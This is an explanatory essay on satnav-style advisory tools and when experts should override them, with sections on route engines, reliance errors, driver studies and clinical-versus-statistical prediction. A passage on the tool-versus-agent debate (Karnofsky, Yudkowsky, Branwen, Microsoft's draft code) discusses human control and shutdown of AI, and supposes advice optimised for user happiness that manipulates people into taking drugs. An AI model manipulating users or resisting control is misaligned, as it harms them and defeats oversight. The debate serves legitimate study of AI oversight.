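# GPS-style advisory tools that supplement expert judgement

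## How a route adviser works and what it leaves to the user

An advisory tool is software that proposes or evaluates a course of action and leaves a person to choose and carry it out. A satnav, for example, proposes a route and gives turn-by-turn directions, but the driver steers and can ignore any of them. A good deal of professional software works the same way. It may suggest a diversion airport to a pilot, a diagnosis to a doctor, or an order of stops to a UPS delivery driver. The person is expected to add something, usually tacit knowledge, which is what an expert knows from practice that isn't in the tool's data, such as which loading bay usually has a lorry standing in it.

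Navigation is a convenient place to start looking for evidence on whether people really do add something. Engineers have published a lot about how these tools work, and the tools are widely used. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) reports that people drive over a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps.

### From a position to a route

The Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite network, supplies only a location, though people blame it for wrong directions. *How GPS Works*, a poster from the US government's coordination office for satellite positioning, explains the method. At least 24 satellites circle the Earth at a height of 20,350 km, and each broadcasts its own position and the exact time. A receiver works out how long a signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Distances from four satellites fix its position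 in three dimensions. (Three would be enough if the receiver's own clock were perfect.) According to *GPS Accuracy*, a phone's reading is typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky and less accurate near buildings, bridges and trees.

GPS satellites supply only the user's position. The government's page *Help with Address, Route, and Map Problems in GPS Devices and Apps* says that "GPS only gives you the blue dot". The map, the directions and most of the mistakes come from software written by private companies such as Google and Apple.

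The route engine, the part of that software that gives the advice, works on a graph, which is a network of points and connecting lines. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fast route search, sets out the usual model, in which each crossing is a point, each stretch of road between crossings is a line, and each line has a weight for each direction of travel. A one-way street has an infinite weight in the forbidden direction. The plain model cannot penalise a slow left turn or forbid an illegal one, so engineers expand the graph until turns have weights of their own. The best route is the path with the smallest total weight, so "best" depends on what the weights measure, which is normally time.

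Those times are predictions. *DuETA* (2022) describes the basic scheme, as used by the Chinese service Baidu Maps. The service produces several candidate routes and adds up the travel times on each route's segments. Google's version is more elaborate, partly because small errors add up over many segments. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system groups segments of 50 to 100 metres into chains of about twenty and treats each chain as a unit. For each chain, a neural network uses the speeds of the last half hour or so, and the average speeds at that time of the week over the past 17 weeks, to forecast the crossing time for a car that arrives now or in ten, twenty, thirty or sixty minutes. A trip across town uses the forecast for "now" at its start and the later forecasts further along, since traffic will have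 changed by the time the car gets there.

According to Google's developer documentation, route estimates depend mostly on live data for nearby segments and more on historical patterns for distant segments and roads with few live signals. A driver who knows a quiet back road may therefore be comparing their own knowledge with little more than an average of past traffic for that day of the week.

Once each stretch of road has a travel time, the engine has to find the fastest route, and simply searching outward from the start is too slow on a continental map. Bläsius et al. survey a faster method that prepares the map in advance. It ranks all the crossings by importance and adds shortcuts between the higher-ranked ones. Two searches, one from the start and one from the destination, then need only move to higher-ranked crossings until they meet. In their tests, ranking the crossings of Europe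 took about six minutes, but this step depends only on the road layout and seldom needs repeating. Loading a new set of travel times took 1.25 seconds. After that, finding a route took about a fifth of a millisecond on average, on a computer nearly ten years old.

Because the engine calculates routes so quickly, it can respond to an ignored instruction almost at once with a new route from the car's present position. It does this without taking account of why the driver turned off. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded commutes and other trips by 17 drivers, most of them in the Philippines and Japan, and found that apps treated deliberate departures as missed turns and steered people back towards the route they had just rejected. One man habitually left Waze running on his usual road because he believed it would learn his preference, but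 months later it still did not put that road first.

### When it pays to override

The tool recommends a complete answer, in this case a single route. An override is a user's decision not to follow that recommendation.

A satnav gives 20 minutes for route A and 22 for route B, and so recommends A. The driver suspects that roadworks have closed part of A. The tool's data contain no closure. If the closure is real, the detour around it will add 6 minutes, and the driver cannot find out without committing to A. Call the driver's probability of a closure *p*. The expected time on A is then

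20(1 − *p*) + 26*p* = 20 + 6*p*,

against a certain 22 on B. Overriding pays when 6*p* is greater than 2, that is, when *p* exceeds one third.

A driver who thinks the road is probably open can therefore still be right to avoid it. In general, the threshold is the time the tool predicts A will save, divided by the delay the driver fears. If A's predicted advantage were 5 minutes instead of 2, the driver would need to be more than 83 percent sure of the closure. If the advantage stayed at 2 minutes but the possible delay were 20 minutes, anything above 10 percent would be enough.

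The hard part is estimating *p*, the chance that A is closed. The driver has to weigh their own suspicion against the lack of a warning from the tool, which is stronger evidence on roads where the tool detects closures more reliably. Suppose the driver saw a notice about roadworks yesterday and puts the chance of a closure at 40 percent, which is over the threshold. On a busy road, a closure soon shows up in the live speeds. If the tool would detect seven in ten closures there, never raises a false alarm, and now shows nothing, the chance drops to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.60), or one in six, and the driver should take A after all. On a lane with so little traffic that the tool would detect only one closure in ten, the same calculation gives 37.5 percent, and the driver should turn off. An expert therefore needs to know roughly how reliably the tool detects closures on a road, as well as knowing the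 road itself.

Outdated maps are another weakness. Dedicated devices receive corrections only when their owners download them, and most owners do not do so regularly, according to the US government's page *How to Report a Mapping Problem Affecting GPS Devices, Apps, and Maps*.

The estimates of 20 and 22 minutes are less certain than they look. When Derrow-Pinion and colleagues checked Google's predictions against real trips over a week in January 2021, the typical error (a root-mean-square figure, which gives extra weight to large errors) ranged from 109 seconds in Singapore to 182 in Tokyo. The 2-minute gap in the example is about that size. This does not by itself justify an override, because errors that fall equally on both sides leave A ahead on average. But A's true advantage is probably somewhat under 2 minutes, because an engine that picks the lowest of several uncertain estimates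 tends to pick routes whose estimates are too low. If the advantage were a minute and a half, the threshold would fall to a quarter.

A route adviser recommends the fastest route, but drivers often care about more than arriving as soon as possible. In the trips that Samson and Sumi recorded, drivers refused toll roads when they were in no hurry, narrow streets when they were in a rental car, and badly lit roads at night. A driver who would rather take three minutes longer than go through an alley has a good reason to override the tool even when every number on the screen is correct, because the fastest route isn't the one they want.

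Overrides of both sorts were common in the study. Of 65 trips, 28 began on the driver's regular route and 37 on the recommended one, and drivers departed from recommendations 153 times. About a third of the departures involved something the driver could see and the app had missed or misjudged, such as a blocked road, a gated estate or a jam that was not there. One driver rejected a detour almost twice as long as his usual road. The app had estimated about 19 minutes for the detour and showed heavy traffic on part of the usual road. Traffic there was flowing freely, and he arrived in about 15 minutes. Samson and Sumi suspect that cars waiting at a long red light had looked like a jam in the data.

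The 53 trips with at least one departure from the recommended route took an average of 3.11 minutes longer than the app's estimate for that route. This is weak evidence that the overrides made trips slower, because nobody drove the recommended routes for comparison, and some departures were missed turns or laps in search of a parking space. The difference also varied widely between trips (a standard deviation of over 12 minutes), and the eight trips with the most departures account for about 70 percent of the extra time. On trips with a single departure, the average difference was 0.13 minutes, or eight seconds.

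### Which part of the job the tool takes over

The driver in the example takes in facts about the roads, works out what they mean for the journey, settles on a route and drives it. A tool can take over any of these tasks. Researchers' standard way of dividing the work comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

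| | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper map | Mapmaker, once; driver for everything since | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Satnav | Mostly the tool; driver sees the road ahead | Tool | Tool proposes, driver decides | Driver |
| Aircraft autopilot | Instruments; pilots monitor | Autopilot compares the flight with its targets | Pilots set the targets | Autopilot |
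| Driverless car | Car | Car | Car, once the passenger names a destination | Car |

The autopilot and the satnav are nearly opposites. A basic autopilot flies the plane but leaves the choice of course to the crew, while a satnav does most of the choosing and none of the driving. Ranking these machines on a single scale from less automation to more, with the driverless taxi at the far end, is therefore misleading. An advisory tool should be judged by how much of the choice it leaves to the user, and the differences can be small. An app that lists three routes with their times leaves more of the choice to the driver than one that starts giving directions for the fastest route as soon as the driver types in an address.

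Products also move between these positions. In *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini*, Daniel (March 2026) announced what she called Google Maps' biggest navigation upgrade in over a decade. According to eWeek's *Google Maps Gets Its ‘Biggest Update in Over a Decade’*, one feature shows drivers what they would trade by taking an alternative route, such as a longer trip for less traffic. The app still recommends a route, but it now also shows some of its analysis, which drivers with other priorities can use to make their own choice.

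Parasuraman and his co-authors also pointed out that when automation takes over part of a person's work, it changes the work that remains. A driver with a satnav supervises a planner instead of planning routes, which is a different skill. Their scheme is more dependable for describing automation than for predicting its results. Jamieson and Skraaning, two specialists in how people work with machines, doubt that frameworks of this kind predict performance well enough to guide design, and a designer cannot tell from the table above which row will get people home fastest.

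### Relying too much and too little

The tool can be right or wrong and the user can follow or override it, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses names from earlier research for these outcomes, and the names appear here with the minutes from the closure example.

| | User follows (route A) | User overrides (route B) |
|---|---|---|
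| **Tool right** (A is open) | Correct adherence: 20 minutes | Detrimental overriding, or under-reliance: 22 minutes, 2 lost |
| **Tool wrong** (A has a closure) | Detrimental adherence, or over-reliance: 26 minutes, 4 lost | Corrective overriding: 22 minutes, 4 saved |

Under-reliance means rejecting the tool when it is right and the user's own choice is worse. Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong and the user could have done better. A local who passed a road closure sign that morning and still followed the satnav into the closure has over-relied on it. A stranger to the town who did the same was only unlucky, because they did not know about the closure.

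The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Here a needless override wastes 2 minutes and a needless detour wastes 4, and the threshold of one third is the first figure divided by the sum of the two. In a cockpit or a hospital, the harms can differ by far more, and a sensible user's readiness to override should change with them.

A count of good outcomes does not show which mistake people are making. Suppose a tool picks the better of two routes on 80 trips out of 100. A driver who always obeys it takes the better route 80 times. A second driver overrides 15 of its 20 bad recommendations but also 15 of its good ones, and so takes the better route 80 times too. The two need different help, because the first never catches an error, while the second catches most errors but loses the benefit by rejecting good recommendations. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following a tool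 when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A change that makes people follow the tool more often may not improve appropriate reliance. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system. They followed its advice more when the display revealed that its assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the specifications, although the experimenters had arranged for that agreement to carry no information about whether the advice was correct.

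Single cases can also mislead. A driver who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A is closed is right to take B, but half the time A will turn out to have been open. Each of those trips would count as under-reliance in the table. Only the pattern over many decisions shows whether someone's overrides are sound.

Researchers also sort the mistakes people make with automation by what the tool did. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a driver follows the satnav down a street too narrow for the van, past a sign that gives the width limit. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it, as when a driver who relies on the satnav for speed-limit warnings gets none and misses a new, lower limit. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary evidence too little. Errors of omission are harder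 to guard against because the user has to notice that a warning is missing, with no advice on the screen to question. A recommended route can lead to both errors at once, since the driver may follow bad directions and also assume that a road is open because the satnav shows no closure.

People disagree about how much a tool should decide. Some think it should only advise, because an expert may have information that the software lacks and must be free to overrule it. Others think it should decide wherever it has a better record than the expert, because people who can reject good advice will sometimes do so. A third view is that it should describe the options without recommending one, so that users have to weigh the evidence themselves instead of accepting an answer.

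## The case for leaving the decision with the expert

People who think tools should only advise can make five claims. The tool's information is incomplete, and the expert sees some of what is missing. The expert can also weigh aims that nobody gave the tool. A person who checks advice before acting on it can stop a mistake before it does harm. Finally, someone must answer for the result, which software cannot do.

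A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a doctor may have to explain a treatment to the patient even if she has never caught an error in the program's diagnoses. A driver may know that a bridge is closed, even though he doesn't answer to anyone for his choice of route.

### Karnofsky's tool and agent

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps to argue that powerful AI would be safer if it only gave advice. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. The institute thought that someone might build an AI vastly more intelligent than humans within the next 20 to 100 years, and it wanted to work out beforehand how to give such a system goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed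 the system would act by itself. Google Maps only scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. He could then print out that route or change the settings to get another.

Karnofsky defined a tool and an agent by their underlying instructions:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D" | "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions score highly on P |
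| Agent | The same calculation | "Execute Action A" |

For a satnav, D is the map and the traffic data, P is a short travel time and A is the fastest route. A satnav displays A, while a driverless car makes the same kind of calculation and then drives the route. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, so anyone able to build the agent could build the tool instead. Watson, the IBM system that spoke its answers on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

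Karnofsky thought the tool safer for two main reasons. First, neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise P in the world, so he saw no reason to expect its display to be deceptive. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but the user could look for the mistake in the reasoning on the screen. Second, people could test a tool's advice before anything depended on it. He imagined a very powerful agent whose designers had a formal argument that its goals were harmless, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people, and still put the chance of disaster at over 90 percent. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure, but he believed that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

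Karnofsky also replied to several objections, including that a tool would have to act to collect data. Under his definition, a tool takes its data, D, as fixed, except perhaps for a few simple and safe ways of fetching more. If further data would help, it can display that suggestion for a person to consider. Another objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theories, and that security would be needed to stop them. The writer Gwern Branwen later replied that agents would outperform tools.

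This safety argument does not depend on the user being good at the task. Karnofsky described Google Maps as "far more intelligent than I am when it comes to planning routes". His reasoning supports having a person decide whether to act on the tool's calculation, but it gives no reason to expect that person to improve the result.

Leaving the decision with the user offers protection only if the user understands the display. A driver can see at a glance that a route goes through the wrong town, but someone who carries out a long technical plan step by step without following the reasoning is in effect acting for the software, so the distinction between tool and agent offers little protection. Turn-by-turn directions are a mild case of this. Samson and Sumi noted that Waze starts giving directions immediately and leaves the driver to look for alternatives, so a driver who just follows them sees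 very little of the summary Karnofsky had in mind.

### What the data leave out

The recommendation can't account for anything missing from D. Some Philippine cities ban certain vehicles from the roads at certain hours, and the rules differ between cities. One person in Samson and Sumi's study recalled an Uber driver who was reluctant to follow Waze into a neighbouring city because he did not know whether he was allowed to drive there. A driver in Hakodate, in northern Japan, looked for roads that were not too slippery in winter.

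To find out why drivers left recommended routes, the researchers filmed the road and the driver with a camera behind each driver's mirror, and had the drivers record their phone screens. They then showed each driver clips that began ten seconds before a departure and asked what had happened. The drivers' reasons fell into four groups, and about half of the departures involved more than one.

| Reason | Share of 153 departures | Example |
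|---|---|---|
| Practicality and common sense | 94% | Making an easy U-turn instead of driving a long loop |
| What the driver saw on the road | 34% | The next street was as jammed as the present one |
| Unsuitable road | 27% | A narrow two-way street full of pedestrians and tricycles |
| Previous experience | 1% | Going back the way the driver had come the day before |

The last row accounts for 2 of the 153 departures, which is surprising if you expect experts to contribute what they remember. It is probably an undercount, because it is hard to judge a detour impractical without remembering something about the alternative. In the interviews, drivers described plenty of such knowledge. One turned off early because he knew that the lights at the next big junction took a long time. Another refused a small road where Waze had repeatedly sent him into a jam. Still, these drivers mostly added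 what they could see through the windscreen or what they preferred.

The researchers excluded people who drive for a living, and 12 of the 17 participants had been driving for five years or less, so any expertise the participants had was limited to their own commutes.

London's taxi drivers are expert navigators who must memorise the city's streets to get a licence, without tools such as Google Maps. Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer, Brunec and colleagues (2025), in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching*, studied how these drivers plan journeys through a network of more than 26,000 streets. The Champalimaud Foundation's *London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies* (2025) describes the procedure. The researchers gave 43 drivers a starting point and a destination and asked them to call out every street and turn in order, as they had done in training.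 Over 315 such runs, they measured how long the drivers paused before naming the first street and each later one.

A driver cannot compare every possible route, because two choices at each of 30 streets give 2³⁰ sequences, just over a billion. In the silence before they spoke, the drivers seemed to settle the complicated junctions first, including ones far from the start, and they filled in the simpler stretches as they spoke. Their pauses did not fit a pattern of planning one street after another from the start. They also took longer over longer streets, which suggests that they had the physical city in mind and not just a diagram of connections. Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco, Coutrot and colleagues (2025), in *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning*, add that the drivers simplify planning by dividing the city into neighbourhoods.

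Fast route engines concentrate on the more important crossings, which is a little like what London taxi drivers do. The University of York's *London cabbies’ planning strategies could help inform future of AI* (2025) contrasts the drivers with a satnav, "which calculates every possible route until it gets to the destination", but no practical route engine does that.

The difference in method matters because a checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the thing it checks. Two satnavs with the same map will miss the same closed road, but a taxi driver who plans from memory might not. However, the researchers measured thinking times and did not test whether the drivers' routes were faster than a satnav's. Daniel McNamee, one of the senior researchers, suggested that a detailed sense of physical space might help drivers allow for streets that are busy at certain times of day,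 but said the study had not addressed this. Amazon's records of where its delivery drivers depart from planned routes are more relevant, because they show what professionals do when a tool has given them a plan.

### Aims nobody gave the tool

Even a perfect data set would not settle what to maximise. In Samson and Sumi's recordings, drivers' reasons for choosing a route included familiarity on 86 percent of trips and a fast arrival time on only 18 percent. One man said he would take an unfamiliar route if it saved at least 10 minutes, but not if it saved 2 to 5. Others wanted to pass a petrol station or a particular restaurant.

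Engineers can add some of these aims to the software, and many apps have a setting for avoiding tolls. One driver in the study left that setting off because he did not know when he set out whether traffic would be bad enough to make the expressway worth the toll. He found out near the turn, when he was driving and could no longer change the setting, so he ignored the instruction and took a smaller road alongside. His preference depended on what he learned on the way, which is the best reason to doubt that more settings will solve the problem, although an app that prompted him at the right moment might have done just as well.

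Drivers have a stronger case for overriding a GPS when they cite their own preferences than when they dispute the facts, because someone who says they dislike dark alleys is unlikely to be wrong about it. But professionals usually decide on behalf of other people. A pilot's fondness for a familiar airport is no reason to divert there if the passengers would be safer elsewhere, and a delivery driver's scenic detour costs the employer money. An expert who overrides a tool for the sake of a patient, a passenger or a firm can be wrong about what that person or firm wants, just as the tool can.

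### Stopping mistakes and answering for them

The claim about catching errors is a matter of multiplication. Suppose a satnav sends a van down a street that is too narrow once in every 200 trips, and the driver notices in time nine times out of ten. The van then gets stuck once in 2,000 trips instead of once in 200. The driver doesn't need to be a better planner than the satnav to achieve this, because recognising that a street is too narrow is much easier than finding the best route across a city.

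This calculation depends on the nine-in-ten rate. If the satnav is nearly always right, drivers may stop checking it, and a rate measured among alert drivers will overstate how often bored ones catch errors. Some errors, like the closure on route A, also can't be seen until it is too late to avoid them. Advice is therefore safest where the user can check it quickly and before anything irreversible happens.

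The claim about responsibility would hold even if people caught no errors. Microsoft adopted six ethical principles for AI in 2018 and describes accountability as "the bedrock for everything else". It explains that machines must stay under effective human oversight, and that the people who design and operate them must remain accountable to everyone else.

That is a good reason to make someone responsible, but it does not show that this person should be the expert. The maker of a driverless car, for example, could accept liability for every journey while the passenger sleeps. Leaving the choice with the expert makes sense only if the person on the spot is best able to explain the decision and to make a different one. This is plausible for a doctor who has examined the patient, but much less so for a delivery driver whose manager penalises every departure from the route, because the driver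 is blamed for the route without being free to choose it.

### Who holds the view now

*AI is not an agent* (Anoush Margaryan, 2025) makes the argument from responsibility in philosophical terms. Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, was answering the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent and not a tool. She distinguishes between seeing AI as a competitor, a collaborator and a tool, and rejects the first two. She argues that collaboration needs partners of similar status who can both act intentionally and bear moral responsibility, which machines cannot do. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can monitor and reflect on its own conduct. She wants a "human at the helm" who uses AI for their own purposes.

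Her essay is about what machines are and offers no evidence on whether people get better results when they make the decisions themselves. A critic could accept her whole account of agency and still prefer an automatic system where it makes fewer mistakes, just as people trust a thermostat without thinking it morally responsible. She also warns that, even under the approach she favors, people may come to depend on their tools and on the logic built into them.

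Microsoft has adopted part of this view as company policy. On 14 September 2026, its AI division published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for its own models and invited public comment in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of capability and task completion, so a model should abandon a task it can complete only by getting round a rule, and should let people shut it down.

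Microsoft is clearly not limiting its models to advice, since a rule about shutdown makes most sense for a system that is already doing something. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the company's goal as AI that works within limits and tends to be specialised, without "high degrees of autonomy", which still allows some autonomy. Microsoft also doesn't assume that people will know better than the machine. The draft predicts that AI will surpass human performance in most tasks within the next decade and, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), describes controlling such systems as "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". Like Karnofsky, the company wants people in control for safety, which doesn't support the claim that an expert's judgement will improve on the machine's.

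### Whether experts know when they know better

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that experts who see something the tool has missed will make better decisions. To do so, they also have to recognise when their own information is better, and follow the tool's advice the rest of the time.

The driver in the earlier example overrides 15 of a tool's 20 bad recommendations and 15 of its 80 good ones. If every bad recommendation leads to a closed road, and each justified override saves 4 minutes while each needless one adds 2, as in the roadworks example, the driver saves 60 minutes and loses 30. A second, more suspicious driver avoids the same 15 closures but overrides 40 good recommendations. That driver saves 60 minutes and loses 80, and would have done better to follow the satnav every time.

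A driver who makes *c* justified overrides and *d* needless ones saves 4*c* − 2*d* minutes, so the threshold of one third applies to the driver's whole record as well as to a single trip. This low threshold helps the case for experts, whose overrides can be wrong more often than right and still save time overall. If a justified override saved two minutes and a needless one lost four, two overrides in three would have to be justified.

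To judge whether their overrides help overall, drivers need to know how those overrides turned out, but someone who avoids route A usually never learns whether it was open. The second driver in the example can truthfully remember avoiding 15 closures, as many as the first, but has no similar memory of the 40 times they avoided a clear road.

Samson and Sumi's results suggest that this is a real problem. None of their drivers thought that leaving the recommended route had made a trip longer. Yet the eight trips with the most departures took, on average, nearly 15 minutes longer than the app had estimated for its own route. Whatever caused the delay, drivers who do not notice it will find it hard to learn from their overrides.

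The pattern of departures also fits poorly with the idea that local knowledge explains them. If it did, drivers should have overruled the app more often on their commutes than on trips to places they rarely visited. They left the recommended route about 2.2 times per commute and 2.5 times per occasional trip. The comparison is imperfect, because people miss more turns on unfamiliar roads and because drivers ignored the recommendation from the outset on some commutes. Samson and Sumi suspect that habit played a part. They mention the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a solution they already know even when a better one is available. Drivers know the most about familiar roads, but they would also take those roads out of habit, and the two reasons may feel much the same to them.

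The London study cannot settle the matter for professionals, because the researchers did not show the taxi drivers a rival route or ask how sure they were of their own. Samson and Sumi's proposal to let Waze's red congestion marking fade as a report ages would at least make the judgement easier. Waze keeps a congested road red until new information arrives, so a report several minutes old looks as reliable as a fresh one. With fading, a driver who can see clear road ahead would know whether they were contradicting a recent measurement or one that was probably out of date.

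## The case for letting the system decide

Many people who could look up the route to the airport and drive there take a taxi instead, because they don't want to plan the journey. The case for letting the system decide starts from the idea that much professional work is like this. If the software usually chooses better than the expert, asking the expert to approve each choice costs money and introduces mistakes. Experts who, like most drivers, rarely find out whether their overrides helped are also badly placed to judge when to override.

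### What it costs to keep a person involved

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) responds to Karnofsky's proposal that AI should calculate and leave people to act. Branwen predicts that systems that act will displace systems that advise, because they are faster, cheaper and eventually better informed.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast computer can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Branwen gives the example of a firm that trades shares by computer. If a human supervisor causes half the delay, faster computers can at most double the firm's trading speed.

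A driver may spend five seconds looking at a route that the engine found in under a millisecond, but that delay hardly matters on a 20-minute trip. It matters more when one person has to approve many decisions. A dispatcher who spends three minutes checking each of 200 delivery routes needs ten hours, and the vans have to wait. The dispatcher will probably start to skim. Branwen expects people in this position to eventually lose the skill to check and to introduce more errors than they correct, which would leave little reason to keep them.

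Chess is Branwen's best example. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. People did improve on the programs' play, but by less as the programs got better. However, chess suits computers unusually well because everything relevant is on the board. It has no equivalent of the blocked loading bay that only the driver knows about.

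Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) on behalf of the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised. He disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally works by making suggestions. Cars change their fuel mix and apply stability control without the driver's approval, and computers reallocate memory without the user's. People overlook this kind of software because it never requires their input. Yudkowsky thought that getting human advice usually takes too much effort or helps too little to be worthwhile.

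He also doubted that a person's approval offers much protection. If you ask a chess computer why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A programmer also can't make software "just make suggestions" without specifying how it scores them, and every score has its own dangers. If the score is how happy the user ends up, the best-scoring advice might be whatever persuades the user to take drugs.

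Yudkowsky thought an advisory AI system would need the same safety specialists as one that acts by itself, but he left open whether an advisory system might still be the best choice. He did not recommend that AI systems act by themselves. His reply weakens the case for human approval without showing that automatic action would be better. If nobody can follow a plan, that may be a reason to reject it.

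Branwen's argument is also mainly a forecast of what companies and armies will do under competition. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly says that AI companies now build agents because it makes business sense and their users want it. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), instead expected specialised tools to win economically. Even if Branwen is right, customers may not be better off. Branwen says it is unclear whether human pilots still make flying safer on balance, given that human error causes most airline accidents. But accident statistics can't answer this, because they include the errors pilots make but not the accidents pilots prevent.

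### Learning by acting

Branwen also argues that a system that acts will learn more, because it can seek out data it lacks, while an advisory system learns only from the data people give it. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then went from professional strength to superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that appeared in no human game. A system that can act can also just report its answer, so in principle it need never do worse than an adviser, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting does not help. *Tools want to become agents* makes the related argument that an adviser's best plan may be to let the software itself act, since the best plan for reaching a goal uses the best resources available and the software is one of them.

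In the roadworks example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that route A is closed. Every driver should then take route B, but if they all do, nobody learns whether A is open. Suppose instead that one system controls 100 cars that will make the trip one after another. It can send the first car down A. Compared with taking B, that car loses 4 minutes if A is closed and saves 2 if A is open, so its expected loss is 1 minute. But there is a 50 percent chance that A is open and the other 99 cars can follow, saving 2 minutes each, so their expected gain is 99 minutes. Sending the first car down A is therefore worthwhile for the group, even though the people in that car lose time on average.

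An advisory tool can do some of this too. Satnav companies already learn from drivers' phones, whether or not the drivers follow directions, and an app could recommend A to one driver in a hundred, though some would refuse. The example also depends on imposing a small loss on one passenger to benefit others. Few people would object to losing 4 minutes, but if a hospital system gave a patient the less promising treatment to learn from the result, that would be an experiment, and doctors need consent for that.

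Branwen points out that a popular route app already affects the traffic it predicts. If every driver takes their own fastest route, everyone's journey can become slower, and in some networks even adding a road makes traffic worse (Braess's paradox). A system that assigned routes could spread the cars out, whereas an advisory tool could do so only if some drivers agreed to take a slower route to benefit others.

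### Statistical rules against expert judgement

The best evidence that a formula can choose better than an expert comes from *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how someone will behave. In one, a clinician forms an overall judgement from the information. In the other, a clerk puts the same facts into a formula that gives each a fixed weight. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would complete a training course or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

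*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared rules with expert judgement across 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts clearly beat them in 6 to 16 percent. The rest were roughly ties. The rules' advantage did not depend much on the subject or on how experienced the experts were. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, although many clinicians think their judgement matters most in interviews.

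Experts did about as well as a formula in about half of the studies, but they seldom did better. Grove and Meehl (1996) looked for a pattern in the few studies where experts did better and found no particular field or type of expert in common. They thought the most likely explanation was chance, combined with the experts in those studies having more information than the formula. Supporters of advisory tools expect experts to help when they have information that the formula lacks.

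A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a person's answer may change with tiredness or with the last case they saw. The formula's weights also come from cases with known outcomes, whereas many clinicians never learn what happened to their patients.

Meehl's example of when to overrule a formula was a professor who goes to the cinema nearly every Friday. A formula will predict that he is going this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. A road closure that the satnav has missed is the same kind of exception. But people think they have found such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that when clinicians could override a formula, their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. Corrections with that record could still save time in the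 roadworks example, but in a test that counts every error equally, at least half of them have to be right to avoid adding errors, so the clinicians would have done better to leave the formula alone.

These studies are about combining information, but people often have to gather it first. A diagnostic formula may need a doctor to notice that a patient's skin looks yellow. A formula also needs a record of many similar cases, which exists for commutes and parole decisions but not for an unprecedented emergency. An accurate prediction does not always settle what to do. A parole board that knows a prisoner has a 20 percent chance of reoffending still has to decide whether that risk is too high.

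### Whose interests the driver serves

A taxi passenger depends on the driver's honesty as well as skill. In *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2019) compared New York taxi drivers with Uber drivers to test how much that honesty matters. Economists use "moral hazard" to mean the temptation to serve yourself at someone else's expense when they can't easily check what you are doing.

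The researchers did not know the best route for any trip when it took place, so they looked for pairs of trips that must have had the same one. Using records from January to June 2016, they paired a taxi trip with an Uber trip only if the two started within 15 minutes of each other, near the same intersection, on the same street and in the same direction of traffic. The ends of the two trips had to match in the same way, except that at airports the same terminal was enough. After some exclusions, 90,431 pairs remained.

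| Type of trip | Average length | Taxi fare | Extra taxi distance compared with Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within central Manhattan | 1.7 miles | Metered | Used as the baseline |
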